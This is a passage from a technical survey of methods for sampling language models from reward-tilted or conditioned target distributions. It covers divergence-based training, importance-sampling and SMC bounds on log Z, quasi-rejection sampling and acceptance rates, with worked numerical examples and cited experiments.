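This has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning, with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward. The table shows this signal for three kinds of text, shifted by a constant where necessary so that a text with the right probability gets zero. The shift does not change the average gradient.

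| Training divergence | Text 1,000 times too rare | Text with the right probability | Text 1,000 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 999 | 0 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon (larger version) | 6.2 | 0 | −0.7 |

Under forward KL, the signal is near −1 for most samples and very large for the few that the model seldom produces but the target makes much more likely, so one rare sample can outweigh the rest of the batch. Reverse KL gives strongly negative signals for texts that are unlikely under the target, which can drive the model away from whole regions and toward a few safe texts. Total variation is robust to outliers, but its signal jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the point where the model's probability matches the target's. That would explain its poor result on text about Muslims, where the base model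 started close to the target. Jensen–Shannon avoids both the very large signals of forward KL and the strongly negative signals of reverse KL.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the starting point was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews and the target was the original GPT-2, so the model could match the target exactly and there was no need to estimate Z. Training on forward KL still made slow progress, and total variation distance even increased, so an unreachable target can't be the only reason forward KL did worse. Reverse KL also caused an early drop in entropy, but the model recovered and reached the target. In the second experiment, Go and colleagues reduced the noise by increasing the batch size to 2,048 for the task of writing "amazing", but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences.

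Huang and colleagues analyze gradient noise in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Forward KL needs no importance weights in this setting because the teacher can be sampled. They prove that when the student matches the teacher, the forward-KL gradient still has sampling noise, while the reverse-KL gradient is exactly zero for every batch. But if the student often generates texts to which the teacher assigns extremely low probability, the gradient noise of reverse KL can exceed that of forward KL by an arbitrarily large factor.

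This is a different source of noise from the one in the word tasks. Go and colleagues weighted the model's own samples and subtracted a constant of 1 from the forward-KL signal. At the target, p(x)/π(x) − 1 is zero for every text, so their gradient noise also disappears there. Their difficulty came from large weights before the model reached the target.

### Evidence from larger models

Kruszewski and colleagues applied the approach to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The target is the base model conditioned on the proof being correct. They trained on 10,000 problems, using divergences between forward KL (α = 0) and reverse KL (α = 1), and tested on 200 others with 256 attempts each. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 does.

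Values of α close to 1 gave high pass@1, matching standard reinforcement learning. At α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of any method tested, and its pass@1 was well above the base model's. GRPO without a drift penalty scored far higher than the base model on single attempts, but the base model scored higher by 16 attempts. Training with either GRPO or α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy for the model, but it could no longer solve some hard ones. With α = 0.25, the model lost the ability to solve only three problems.

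The noise seen in GPT-2 persisted at this scale. Training was unstable at α of 0.5 or below unless Kruszewski and colleagues capped each sample's signal at 10. With α = 0.25, a correct proof reaches the cap when it is about 24 times too rare. A proof that is 1,000 times too rare gets the same signal, so the cap weakens the correction that should restore missing texts.

The Lean results are evidence about usefulness and only indirectly about closeness to the target. A model could keep one correct proof per problem, drop a hundred others, and lose nothing on pass@256 if it produced the remaining proof often enough. Kruszewski and colleagues do not report divergences from the target. They also leave open whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes which model is optimal or because it changes the path of training, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

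In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues for the first explanation. As β falls, the graded target converges to the pass/fail target in forward KL but not in reverse KL, which stays infinite. When the network cannot represent the graded target, lowering β increases the penalty on failures so much that training favors a narrow model that rarely fails. Dymetman also coauthored the work of Korbak, Go and Kruszewski, so these studies are not independent.

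In a small example with five possible answers, three pass, and their target probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One model matches these proportions exactly but fails 7% of the time. A second model fails only 2% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of its probability and the first two 5% each. The first model has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the pass/fail target and a forward KL of 0.07 nats, compared with 0.54 and 0.91 nats for the second. Yet when β is below about 0.064, the second model has the lower reverse KL from the graded target. A user who takes only one answer might reasonably prefer the second model, since it passes more often.

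Huang and colleagues propose penalizing only changes in the mix of correct answers, so that a higher pass rate is not itself penalized. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. The new penalty preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary drift penalty and allowed higher accuracy. This suggests that an ordinary drift penalty can reduce accuracy more than is necessary to preserve variety.

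Other recent papers apply the same divergences to different pairs of distributions. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL penalty for mathematical reasoning on the same Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. But both penalties measured the trained model's divergence from a reference model, not from the reward-tilted target. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses f-divergences to separate answers with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards. A larger divergence is better there, and with some choices of f, the model ends up giving only the highest-scoring answers, which is the collapse that a reward-tilted target is meant to prevent.

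## Bounds that check the estimates

When an estimate of log Z misses part of the target, the error is not visible in the estimate, and both KL divergences computed from it are wrong too. Even a few exact samples from the target are enough to bound log Z from below and above. The gap between the bounds also limits how far the proposal can be from the target.

### Averaging the log weight in two directions

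Both bounds average the logarithm of the importance weight, P(x)/q(x). Over samples from the proposal, the average is

E_q[log(P(x)/q(x))] = log Z − KL(q||p),

and over exact samples from the target it is

E_p[log(P(x)/q(x))] = log Z + KL(p||q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so proposal samples give a lower bound on log Z and target samples give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is KL(q||p) + KL(p||q), the symmetrized KL divergence.

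In the four-answer example, with the base model as the proposal, the log weight is the reward, which is 0 for A and B and 1.386 for C and D. The base model answers C or D 20% of the time, so the lower bound is 0.277. The target answers C or D 50% of the time, so the upper bound is 0.693. Log Z is 0.470, which lies between them, and the gap of 0.416 nats is the sum of the base model's reverse KL (0.193) and forward KL (0.223).

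Subtracting one bound from the other cancels Z, so the gap can be measured without knowing Z. If the trained model is the proposal, the gap is the sum of the model's two divergences, so it is an upper limit on each. The bounds are 0.465 and 0.475 for the well-trained model. They are 0.336 and 1.820 for the model that almost never answers D, and nearly all of that gap comes from the upper bound.

The upper bound is harder to get. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, explain that a lower bound only requires finding regions that hold much of the probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more elsewhere. Approximate target samples don't guarantee an upper bound. If someone reweights samples from the model that almost never answers D and treats them as target samples, D will usually be absent, and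 the supposed upper bound will then be 0.336, which is below the true value.

Grosse and colleagues studied statistical models, where Z measures how well a model with unknown parameters accounts for a dataset. They simulated data by drawing parameters from the prior and then generating data from them, which makes those parameters an exact sample from the posterior for those data. Real data come with no such sample, and the researchers knew of no accurate upper bound for that case. They suggested testing an estimator on simulated data that resemble the real data, which gives a rough idea of its accuracy but no guarantee.

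### Tightening both bounds with K samples

Averaging the reciprocal of the weight over exact samples from the target estimates 1/Z. In the example, half the target's answers have weight 1 and half have weight 4, so the average reciprocal is 0.625, or 1/1.6. Statisticians call this the harmonic mean estimator. Grosse and colleagues found that it can be extremely poor even with exact samples, because it goes from the target to a very different distribution in one step. They instead used many small steps through intermediate distributions, going forward for the lower bound and backward from an exact sample for the upper bound.

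Using more proposal samples also tightens the bounds. For the lower bound, one averages log Ẑ over many runs, where Ẑ is the importance-sampling estimate of Z from K proposal samples. The upper bound uses the same average, except that one of the K samples in each run comes from the target.

A single target sample per run is enough because of the identity

q(x₁)⋯q(x_K) × Ẑ/Z = (1/K) Σᵢ p(xᵢ) Πⱼ≠ᵢ q(xⱼ).

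The right side describes choosing one of the K positions at random, filling it from the target, and filling the rest from the proposal. The left side is the probability of an ordinary set of K proposal samples, multiplied by Ẑ/Z. Ẑ/Z is therefore the ratio of two probability distributions over sets of K texts, and the argument for one sample carries over to K. With the base model as the proposal, the bounds are:

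| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.693 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.597 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.537 | 0.135 |
| 16 | 0.452 | 0.487 | 0.035 |

Adding a trained model's average score to the bounds on log Z gives bounds on its reverse KL. The lopsided model's average score was 0.308, so the bounds for K = 16 put its reverse KL between 0.760 and 0.795. The well-trained model's average score was −0.465, which puts its reverse KL between −0.013 and 0.022. The true value is 0.005. The upper bound is low enough to show that this model is close to the target, but the range is too wide to determine how close.

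### Sequential Monte Carlo and twist functions

Importance sampling evaluates only finished texts. If almost every text fails, most of the computation goes into completing texts that were already unpromising after a few tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works on partial texts instead. It keeps K of them, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial text by one token v drawn from the proposal.
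2. Give each extended text the weight [a(v|prefix)/q(v|prefix)] × [ψ(prefix + v)/ψ(prefix)].
3. Draw K texts from the current K, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and others disappear.

The twist function ψ forecasts the final reward factor, exp(r(x)/β), from the text so far. At the last token, the actual factor replaces the forecast. The product of the average weights at each step is an estimate of Z. Zhao and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased for any twist function, although a bad forecast makes it noisier.

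The best possible forecast for a prefix is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's continuations. Suppose each answer in the example has two tokens, A and C share one first token, and B and D share another. The base model gives these first tokens probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The best possible forecasts are then (0.50 + 0.60)/0.65 = 1.69 and (0.30 + 0.20)/0.35 = 1.43. Multiplying each probability by its forecast and dividing by Z gives 0.6875 and 0.3125, which are exactly the target's probabilities for the two first tokens.

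Computing perfect forecasts requires the same intractable sums as exact sampling, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the forecasts. Their contrastive method minimizes the forward KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to the distribution implied by the forecasts, summed over all prefix lengths. Training raises the forecasts for prefixes of target samples and lowers them for prefixes that are too probable under the current forecasts.

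The forecasts can also improve the proposal. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the forecasts and renormalizing gives what Zhao and colleagues call the twist-induced proposal. With perfect forecasts, this proposal equals the target, and one particle gives the exact Z.

### Running the upper bound from one exact sample

The average of log Ẑ over ordinary SMC runs is a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by planting an exact target sample among the particles. One randomly chosen position copies the planted text token by token, while the other K − 1 particles grow as usual. At each resampling step, one random position must keep the planted prefix, and the others resample normally and may copy it too. The average of log Ẑ over these runs is the upper bound.

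The gap between these bounds is a symmetrized KL divergence between two distributions over the complete record of a run, including every token and every resampling choice. Keeping only one final text from the record cannot increase a KL divergence, so the gap is also an upper limit on the symmetrized KL divergence between the target and the distribution of texts that SMC returns. This limit is useful because computing the probability that SMC returns a particular text would require summing over all possible runs, which is infeasible.

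For some targets, getting an exact sample takes almost no extra computation. In infilling, a model must write a passage that leads into a given continuation. If the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target defined by the last 10, for the same reason that simulated parameters are an exact posterior sample given the data simulated from them. This works only when the condition comes from the simulation itself, so it doesn't help when the target is a toxic story or a highly rated answer to a particular prompt. Exact samples from those targets usually have to come from rejection sampling, which can be slow.

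### What agreement between the bounds guarantees

Each bound holds on average over runs, but a single run can land on the wrong side. Grosse and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that an ordinary run overestimates log Z by b nats or more with probability at most exp(−b), which is about 5% for an error of 3 nats. This limit doesn't cover underestimates by an ordinary run, but the same limit applies to underestimates by a run with an exact sample. Grosse and colleagues conclude that if the two results agree to within about 1 nat, the estimate is very unlikely to be off by more than a few nats.

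An error of a few nats did not matter for their purpose, but it would be larger than most of the divergences in the language-model experiments described so far. The two calculations can also agree when both are wrong. Suppose the proposal is the model that almost never answers D, and there is only one exact target sample. With probability 7/8, the sample is A, B or C, every weight is 1.40, and both calculations give 0.336, which is 0.134 too low.

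More generally, if a proposal misses a share m of the target's probability but is otherwise accurate, one exact sample will miss the loss with probability 1 − m. The estimate of log Z is then too low by −log(1 − m), the same amount as the reverse KL found earlier. Small losses are therefore easy to miss, while a loss of 99% is missed only 1% of the time. With 20 exact samples, the chance of missing the loss of D falls to 7%, and the chance of missing the loss of half the target is about one in a million.

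Tight bounds on log Z do not imply that the trained model is close to the target. Using the well-trained model as a proposal determines log Z to within 0.01, but the lopsided model is 0.778 nats from the target. Each prompt also needs its own bounds and exact samples.

### Toxic stories, reviews and infilling

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on small models and very short texts. In their hardest task, TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a" for 10 tokens. A continuation passed only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. The base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one passing continuation, so log Z is very roughly −12 to −14.

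Importance sampling from the base model generally found no passing text, and its lower bound stayed near −36. That value was an artifact, because Zhao and colleagues replaced zero weights with 10^−16 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. SMC with learned forecasts and the base model as the proposal brought the two bounds together given enough samples. The twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Resampling made no visible difference with this second proposal, because the proposal already used the forecasts.

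The researchers also used the bounds to measure the divergence of six trained samplers from three targets:

- toxic stories of 20 tokens from the TinyStories model, weighted by the classifier's probability of toxicity,
- product reviews of 10 tokens from GPT-2 Medium, beginning "I bought this" and weighted by the probability of a one-star rating,
- infilling of 15 tokens before a given 10-token continuation, averaged over 2,000 continuations.

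Four of the samplers were twist-induced proposals, which differed only in how the forecasts were trained. Besides the contrastive method, there was a reinforcement-learning method that makes each forecast consistent with the forecasts one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's, and FUDGE predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will meet the condition. The other two samplers were PPO, which minimizes reverse KL, and distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes forward KL. The table gives reverse KL and then forward KL, in nats:

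| Sampler | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| Reinforcement-learning twists | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.35, 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.93, 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |

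On toxic stories, PPO came first in reverse KL but third in forward KL. Zhao and colleagues measured both directions partly to expose this kind of poorer coverage.

To estimate log Z for the toxic stories, they computed bounds from 500 samples, took the midpoint, and used the median over all methods and training runs. An error in this shared estimate would raise one KL divergence and lower the other by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. The sums for toxic stories are 2.18 for contrastive twists, 2.21 for DPG and 2.30 for PPO. The averages over 2,000 samples had 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.05 to 0.10, so these results do not show a clear difference between contrastive twists and DPG.

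Contrastive twists did best on reviews in both directions of KL divergence. PPO's results there varied widely between training runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.31 for its reverse KL. The comparison is also weak evidence of how PPO performs as developers normally use it, because all six methods trained a component that adjusts the base model's token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also gave each method the same number of samples and didn't tune how many updates PPO made per batch.

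DPG was clearly the best at infilling, where it could train directly on exact samples. PPO learned only from its own samples, and its forward KL was almost three times as large. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not. They sensibly used DPG as the proposal for estimating log Z in this task. By the exp(L) rule, DPG's average forward KL of 4.90 nats requires about 130 samples, well below the 500 they used, while PPO's 14.07 nats would require more than a million.

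They needed exact samples, which limited the targets they could measure. Collecting 2,000 toxic stories took several hours, even though that target was fairly mild. For a sharper target, which used the tenth power of the classifier's probability, they had no exact samples, so they showed an example story instead of reporting divergences. Developers who choose a small β face the same difficulty.

### Too few particles for a close match

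Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, argue against using the bounds to judge SMC at ordinary particle counts, because the gap is only an upper limit on the divergence and may be loose. The four-answer example supports them. With the base model as the proposal and no intermediate resampling, SMC reduces to soft best-of-K, whose exact distribution is easy to calculate here. For K = 4, the gap is 0.135 nats and the true symmetrized KL is 0.057. For K = 16, the gap is 0.035 and the true value is 0.004, so the gap overstates the divergence about tenfold.

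They also object that the method cannot compare SMC with other ways of choosing among samples, such as best-of-n. This objection is fair for procedures whose text probabilities are unknown, but it does not apply to trained models such as those from PPO and DPG. Their probabilities can be computed, and the same good estimate of log Z can be used for all of them.

Their main objection is that SMC with a practical number of particles is not close to the target at all. They prove that the total variation distance between the target and SMC's output, when the base model is the proposal, is at most

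√(C/N) × (H + Σ √χ²),

where N is the number of particles, H the number of tokens, and C the largest factor by which the target raises any next-token probability. The sum adds up the forecast errors, measured by chi-squared divergence at each prefix length before the last. Even with perfect forecasts and C = 2, a guarantee of 0.1 for a 64-token text would take about 820,000 particles. With 32 particles, the formula gives 16, which is no guarantee, since the distance can never exceed 1.

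That formula gives a sufficient number of particles, and fewer may be enough. But Golowich and colleagues also prove that in some cases SMC needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of H, even when the forecasts are perfect. The cause is resampling, which makes particles compete with one another. A variant that accepts or rejects each new token separately avoids this problem. If the forecasts are perfect, it samples exactly from the target with a single particle.

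Another of their results is that the total variation distance between the samples' distribution and the target is at most half the average relative error of Ẑ. For four base-model draws in the example, this bound is 0.154 and the true distance is 0.118, so the bound can be fairly tight. However, computing it requires the true Z.

For their experiments, they chose a task in which both Z and the target are known. The base distribution is a language model's output for one prompt, and the target is the same model's output for another prompt. The reward factor is the ratio of the two probabilities, so Z is exactly 1, and anyone can sample the target by using its prompt. Since they did not expect a close match, they used a weaker test, the log-probability discrepancy. It works as follows:

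1. Collect texts from SMC and from the target.
2. For each token position, compute the average log-probability that the language model gives to the token under a test prompt, separately for the two collections.
3. Add up the absolute differences over all positions and test prompts.

The test prompts were the two that define the task. Estimates of the discrepancy are stable and take little compute. The discrepancy is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a large value is evidence of a mismatch. A small value is weak evidence of closeness, because the discrepancy can also be zero when the distributions are very different. If each answer in the four-answer example is one token, and the base model and target supply the test probabilities, a model that answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.044, 0.456, 0.500 and 0 has a discrepancy of zero. Because it never answers D, its forward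 KL is infinite, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.39, which is worse than the base model's 0.30.

Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with 32 particles on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to generate 64-token story openings. They made the forecasts wrong to varying degrees by mixing in the model's probabilities for the same story in another style, such as a news article. Across 50 such forecasts, the discrepancy correlated with the forecasts' KL error at 0.81. In a similar task, the average discrepancy fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC did better than best-of-n throughout.

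On mathematics problems, closeness to the target was a poor guide to accuracy. The target was the base model conditioned on a correct answer, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model predicted whether a partial solution would succeed. On most MATH-500 problems, SMC with 32 particles was correct at least as often as best-of-32. But when the researchers varied the sharpness of the predictions on 10 problems, predictions with a larger chi-squared divergence from the target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper predictions remove more wrong partial solutions but also lose some correct ones.

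## Acceptance rates as a measure of closeness

Some samplers propose texts and keep only a share of them, so that the kept texts follow the target exactly or nearly so. That share, called the acceptance rate, is easy to count. Developers also use the term for the share of a model's texts that pass a filter. The sampler's rate gives an upper bound on the forward KL from the target to the proposal, while the filter's rate gives a lower bound.

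### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling requires a proposal q and a number M that no importance weight P(x)/q(x) exceeds. It has three steps:

1. Draw a text x from q.
2. Divide its weight, P(x)/q(x), by M.
3. Keep the text with that probability. Otherwise discard it and start again.

The probability of proposing x and then keeping it is q(x) × P(x)/(M q(x)), or P(x)/M. Because q(x) cancels, the kept texts follow the target exactly, however poor the proposal is. Summing this probability over all texts gives an acceptance rate of Z/M.

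In the four-answer example, with the base model as the proposal, the weights are 1 for A and B and 4 for C and D, so M is 4. The sampler keeps every C and D and a quarter of the As and Bs, and its acceptance rate is 1.6/4, or 40%. The table gives the same calculation for the trained models from earlier sections.

| Proposal | Largest weight, M | Acceptance rate | −log(acceptance rate) | Forward KL |
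|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Well-trained model | 1.82 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Lopsided model | 12 | 13% | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| Model that almost never answers D | 200,000 | 0.0008% | 11.7 | 1.35 |

The lopsided model has the same average reward as the target, but getting one accepted answer from it takes 7.5 draws on average, compared with 2.5 from the base model. Training that matched the average reward therefore made the model less efficient for sampling from the target.

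When M is the largest weight, the acceptance rate is 1 divided by the largest value of p(x)/q(x). The forward KL is the target's average of log(p(x)/q(x)), and an average cannot exceed the maximum, so

KL(p||q) ≤ −log(acceptance rate).

The total variation distance is likewise at most 1 minus the acceptance rate, so a high rate proves that the proposal is close to the target. For the well-trained model, a rate of 88% limits the forward KL to 0.13 nats and the total variation distance to 0.12. A low rate does not prove that the proposal is far from the target, because a single answer that the proposal gives too rarely can determine M. The model that almost never answers D is only 0.125 from the target in total variation distance, but the sampler accepts only about one in 125,000 of its answers.

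The acceptance rate also depends on how far M is above the smallest valid value. Using M = 40 for the base model would lower the rate to 4% with no change to the model. With the base model as the proposal, exp(r_max/β) is a safe choice of M, where r_max is the highest possible reward. But if r_max is 1, the best answer to a given prompt scores only 0.7, and β is 0.1, this M is about 20 times larger than necessary.

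Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that rejection sampling from a reward-tilted target can take on the order of exp(r_max/β) draws. The number of draws depends on how often the base model writes texts with nearly the highest reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the worst case is about 22,000 draws, when high-scoring texts are so rare that Z stays close to 1. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Z is about 2,200 and the sampler takes only about 10 draws.

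Multiplying the acceptance rate by M gives an estimate of Z. Averaging the weights of the same draws estimates Z at least as precisely, because the random decision to keep or discard each text only adds noise.

### Capping the weights

For most trained models, nobody knows the largest weight. The largest weight in a sample is not a safe substitute, since the texts with the largest weights are often the ones that the model seldom produces. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, propose quasi-rejection sampling, which works with any positive M. It keeps a text with probability

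min(1, P(x)/(M q(x))),

so a text whose weight is above M is always kept. M is now a cap on the weights, and the texts that the sampler keeps follow the distribution

p_M(x) = min(P(x), M q(x))/Z_M,

where Z_M is the sum of the numerator over all texts. The acceptance rate is Z_M/M.

Raising the cap brings p_M closer to the target and lowers the acceptance rate. For the lopsided model, the trade-off is as follows:

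| Cap M | Acceptance rate | Target probability lost | Total variation from target | Forward KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 13% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cap of 0.4, every weight is above the cap, so the sampler accepts every sample and its output still follows the lopsided model's distribution. A low enough cap can give a 100% acceptance rate for any proposal whose weights are all above zero.

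Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between p_M and the target is at most the target's probability on texts with weights above M. This bound is the coverage function of Block and Shetty, evaluated at M/Z. In the example, the bound is 0.69 for every cap M from 1 to 8, because A and C both have weights of at least 10. It falls to zero only when the cap reaches 12.

The column for lost probability gives a tighter bound. Huang, Block and colleagues analyze the same kind of capped sampler with the base model as the proposal. They point out that any target probability above the cap is "effectively lost". The lost share is

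Σ max(0, p(x) − (M/Z) q(x)) = 1 − Z_M/Z,

and the total variation distance cannot exceed it. Since Z_M is M times the acceptance rate, one can calculate the lost share from the acceptance rate, the cap and Z.

In their version, the sampler stops after N draws and returns an ordinary base-model sample if it has accepted none. This cutoff adds at most ½ exp(−N(1 − lost share)Z/M) to the distance. In the four-answer example with M = 4, the lost share is zero and the sampler rejects all seven draws 2.8% of the time, so its output distribution is within 0.01 of the target.

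Huang, Block and colleagues use this sampler to study best-of-n. A rejection sampler can accept only one of the n texts it draws, while best-of-n returns the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n therefore needs roughly as many draws to match a distribution's average reward as rejection sampling needs to imitate that distribution. If no text is more than C times as likely under the distribution as under the base model, somewhat more than C draws are enough. If only the average ratio is limited, some texts can have much larger ratios, and more draws are needed to avoid missing them. More draws also increase the risk of the over-optimization described earlier, and the bound on the resulting loss in true reward grows as √n.

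### Tests of quasi-rejection sampling

Eikema and colleagues estimate the total variation distance and the forward KL between p_M and the target with the importance-sampling formulas given earlier, replacing π(x) with p_M(x). The same draws also give estimates of Z and Z_M, so one set of draws from the proposal is enough to plot the distance against the acceptance rate for every cap, without running the sampler.

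The first test of the method used whole numbers instead of texts. The target and proposal were Poisson distributions with means 11 and 10. The weight of a number x is 1.1^x/e, which has no maximum, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible. Only numbers of 26 or more have weights above a cap of 4, and the target produces one of these about once in 12,000 draws. At an acceptance rate of 25%, the estimated total variation distance was below 0.0001.

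The text experiments used GPT-2 models that earlier researchers had trained to minimize forward KL. One target required the word "amazing". The other required biographies to be about scientists and half of them about women.

| Target | Acceptance rate | Texts that meet the condition | Total variation | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 10% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| "Amazing" | 0.1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
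| Biographies | 10% | 99.8% scientists, 44% women | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Biographies | 0.1% | 99.8% scientists, 49% women | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Every text contained "amazing" at both acceptance rates, yet the total variation distance differed by a factor of 17. In a more extreme example from Eikema and colleagues, a sampler that produces only two fluent sentences about scientists, one of them about a woman, would meet the biography condition perfectly and still be extremely far from the target.

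The best result for "amazing" may have saved no computation, since it took about 1,000 draws per accepted text. Go and colleagues counted the word in about 1 in 1,000 GPT-2 texts, so drawing from GPT-2 and discarding texts without the word would give exact samples with about the same number of draws. The saving is clearer at an acceptance rate of 10%, where allowing a modest error reduces the draws per text about a hundredfold.

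The same acceptance rate can also correspond to very different distances. In a paraphrasing test, the target was GPT-2 conditioned on its output being close in meaning to a given sentence, as measured by another network. The proposal translated the sentence into German and back. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000, the estimated total variation distances for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and almost 0.

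These estimates cannot include texts that the proposal never produces. The translation model chose only among its 30 most likely tokens at each step, so any paraphrase that needed a less likely token was missing from both the samples and the estimate of Z. Eikema and colleagues prove that, as the cap rises, the true bound then approaches the share of the target distribution that the proposal misses, instead of zero. The loss of D went undetected earlier for the same reason.

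The method still has an advantage over Metropolis–Hastings samplers, which move from one text to the next and converge to the target after enough steps. The probability that such a sampler returns a given text is hard to compute, so its divergence from the target is unknown. These samplers also repeat texts. Using a comparable amount of compute, ten draws per output, one of them produced 1,000 texts containing "amazing", of which only 63% were distinct.

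### Filters and the forward KL

With a pass/fail target, the simplest sampler draws texts from a trained model π and keeps every one that passes, whatever its weight. This is quasi-rejection sampling with a cap close to zero. The acceptance rate is the model's pass rate, and the kept texts follow π⁺, which is π conditioned on passing. Their distribution matches the target only if π already gives passing texts the right relative probabilities.

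Kim and colleagues design a sampler around the identity used earlier to check published values against pass rates:

KL(p||π) = KL(p||π⁺) − log(acceptance rate).

It holds because the target produces only passing texts, and for any passing text π⁺(x) is π(x) divided by the acceptance rate. The last term is the cost of the filter, and KL(p||π⁺) is the error that remains after filtering, so training that lowers the forward KL lowers a limit on both. In the four-answer example with only C and D passing, the terms are:

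| Proposal | Acceptance rate | −log(acceptance rate) | Forward KL after filtering | Forward KL before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Well-trained model | 45% | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided model | 50% | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.88 |

The lopsided model's answers pass most often, but it is the furthest from the target. Filtering cannot correct the mix of its passing answers, which has nine Ds for every C, while the target has three Cs for every D.

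### The tests of GUARD

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model toward the target by minimizing forward KL and then filters the model's output. In their first test, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". The base model did so in 0.23% of its texts. Training on 800,000 samples raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, and the forward KL after filtering was 0.633 nats. By the identity above, training reduced the forward KL before filtering from 6.07 nats to 1.51.

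These divergences are more reliable than most because the researchers had exact samples from the target. They drew about a million texts from the base model and kept the roughly 2,300 that passed. This was enough to estimate the logarithm of the base model's pass rate to within about 0.02 nats.

Filtering the base model's samples would have been the better choice for anyone who needed no more than about 1,800 texts, because the 800,000 samples used for training would have yielded that many exact samples from the target. GUARD uses fewer draws only for larger numbers of texts, and its output distribution is still 0.633 nats from the target.

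In the second test, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short everyday stories had to continue an unhappy opening and finish with a happy sentence, meaning one that a classifier scored above 0.98. The acceptance rate rose about 60-fold, from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Both tests compared GUARD's training with fine-tuning on passing samples from the base model. The fine-tuned model improved for a while and then leveled off. Few base-model samples passed, so there was little to learn from, and the samples kept coming from the base model as the trained model moved away from it. GUARD samples from the model being trained, so more samples pass as the model improves.

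A prompt such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the passing texts were far from the target distribution. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the beginning, whereas the word was spread fairly evenly across positions in the target's texts. It also tended to write without a specific topic. In the story task, prompted stories turned cheerful too early. The passing texts were also less varied (see the next section).

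The prompt was still useful because it supplied enough passing texts for training to begin. The most successful version of GUARD first fine-tuned the model on the passing texts from 10,000 prompted samples, then trained it toward the target, which corrected much of the distortion.

Kim and colleagues also added quasi-rejection sampling to the filter, starting from a model whose passing texts were about 2 nats from the target. They divided the texts into ten groups by the position of "amazing" and measured the KL divergence between the groups' shares, which cannot exceed the full divergence. Halving this group-level divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as filtering alone, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many.

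### Other ways to raise the rate

A sampler that always passes can be about as far from the target as one that rarely does. The sampler described earlier guarantees a 100% acceptance rate by forcing "amazing" as the last token, yet its forward KL is 6.06 nats. The base Gemma-2B model passes 0.23% of the time, and its forward KL is 6.07 nats. Filtering out failing texts would remove all of the base model's divergence but none of the forced sampler's.

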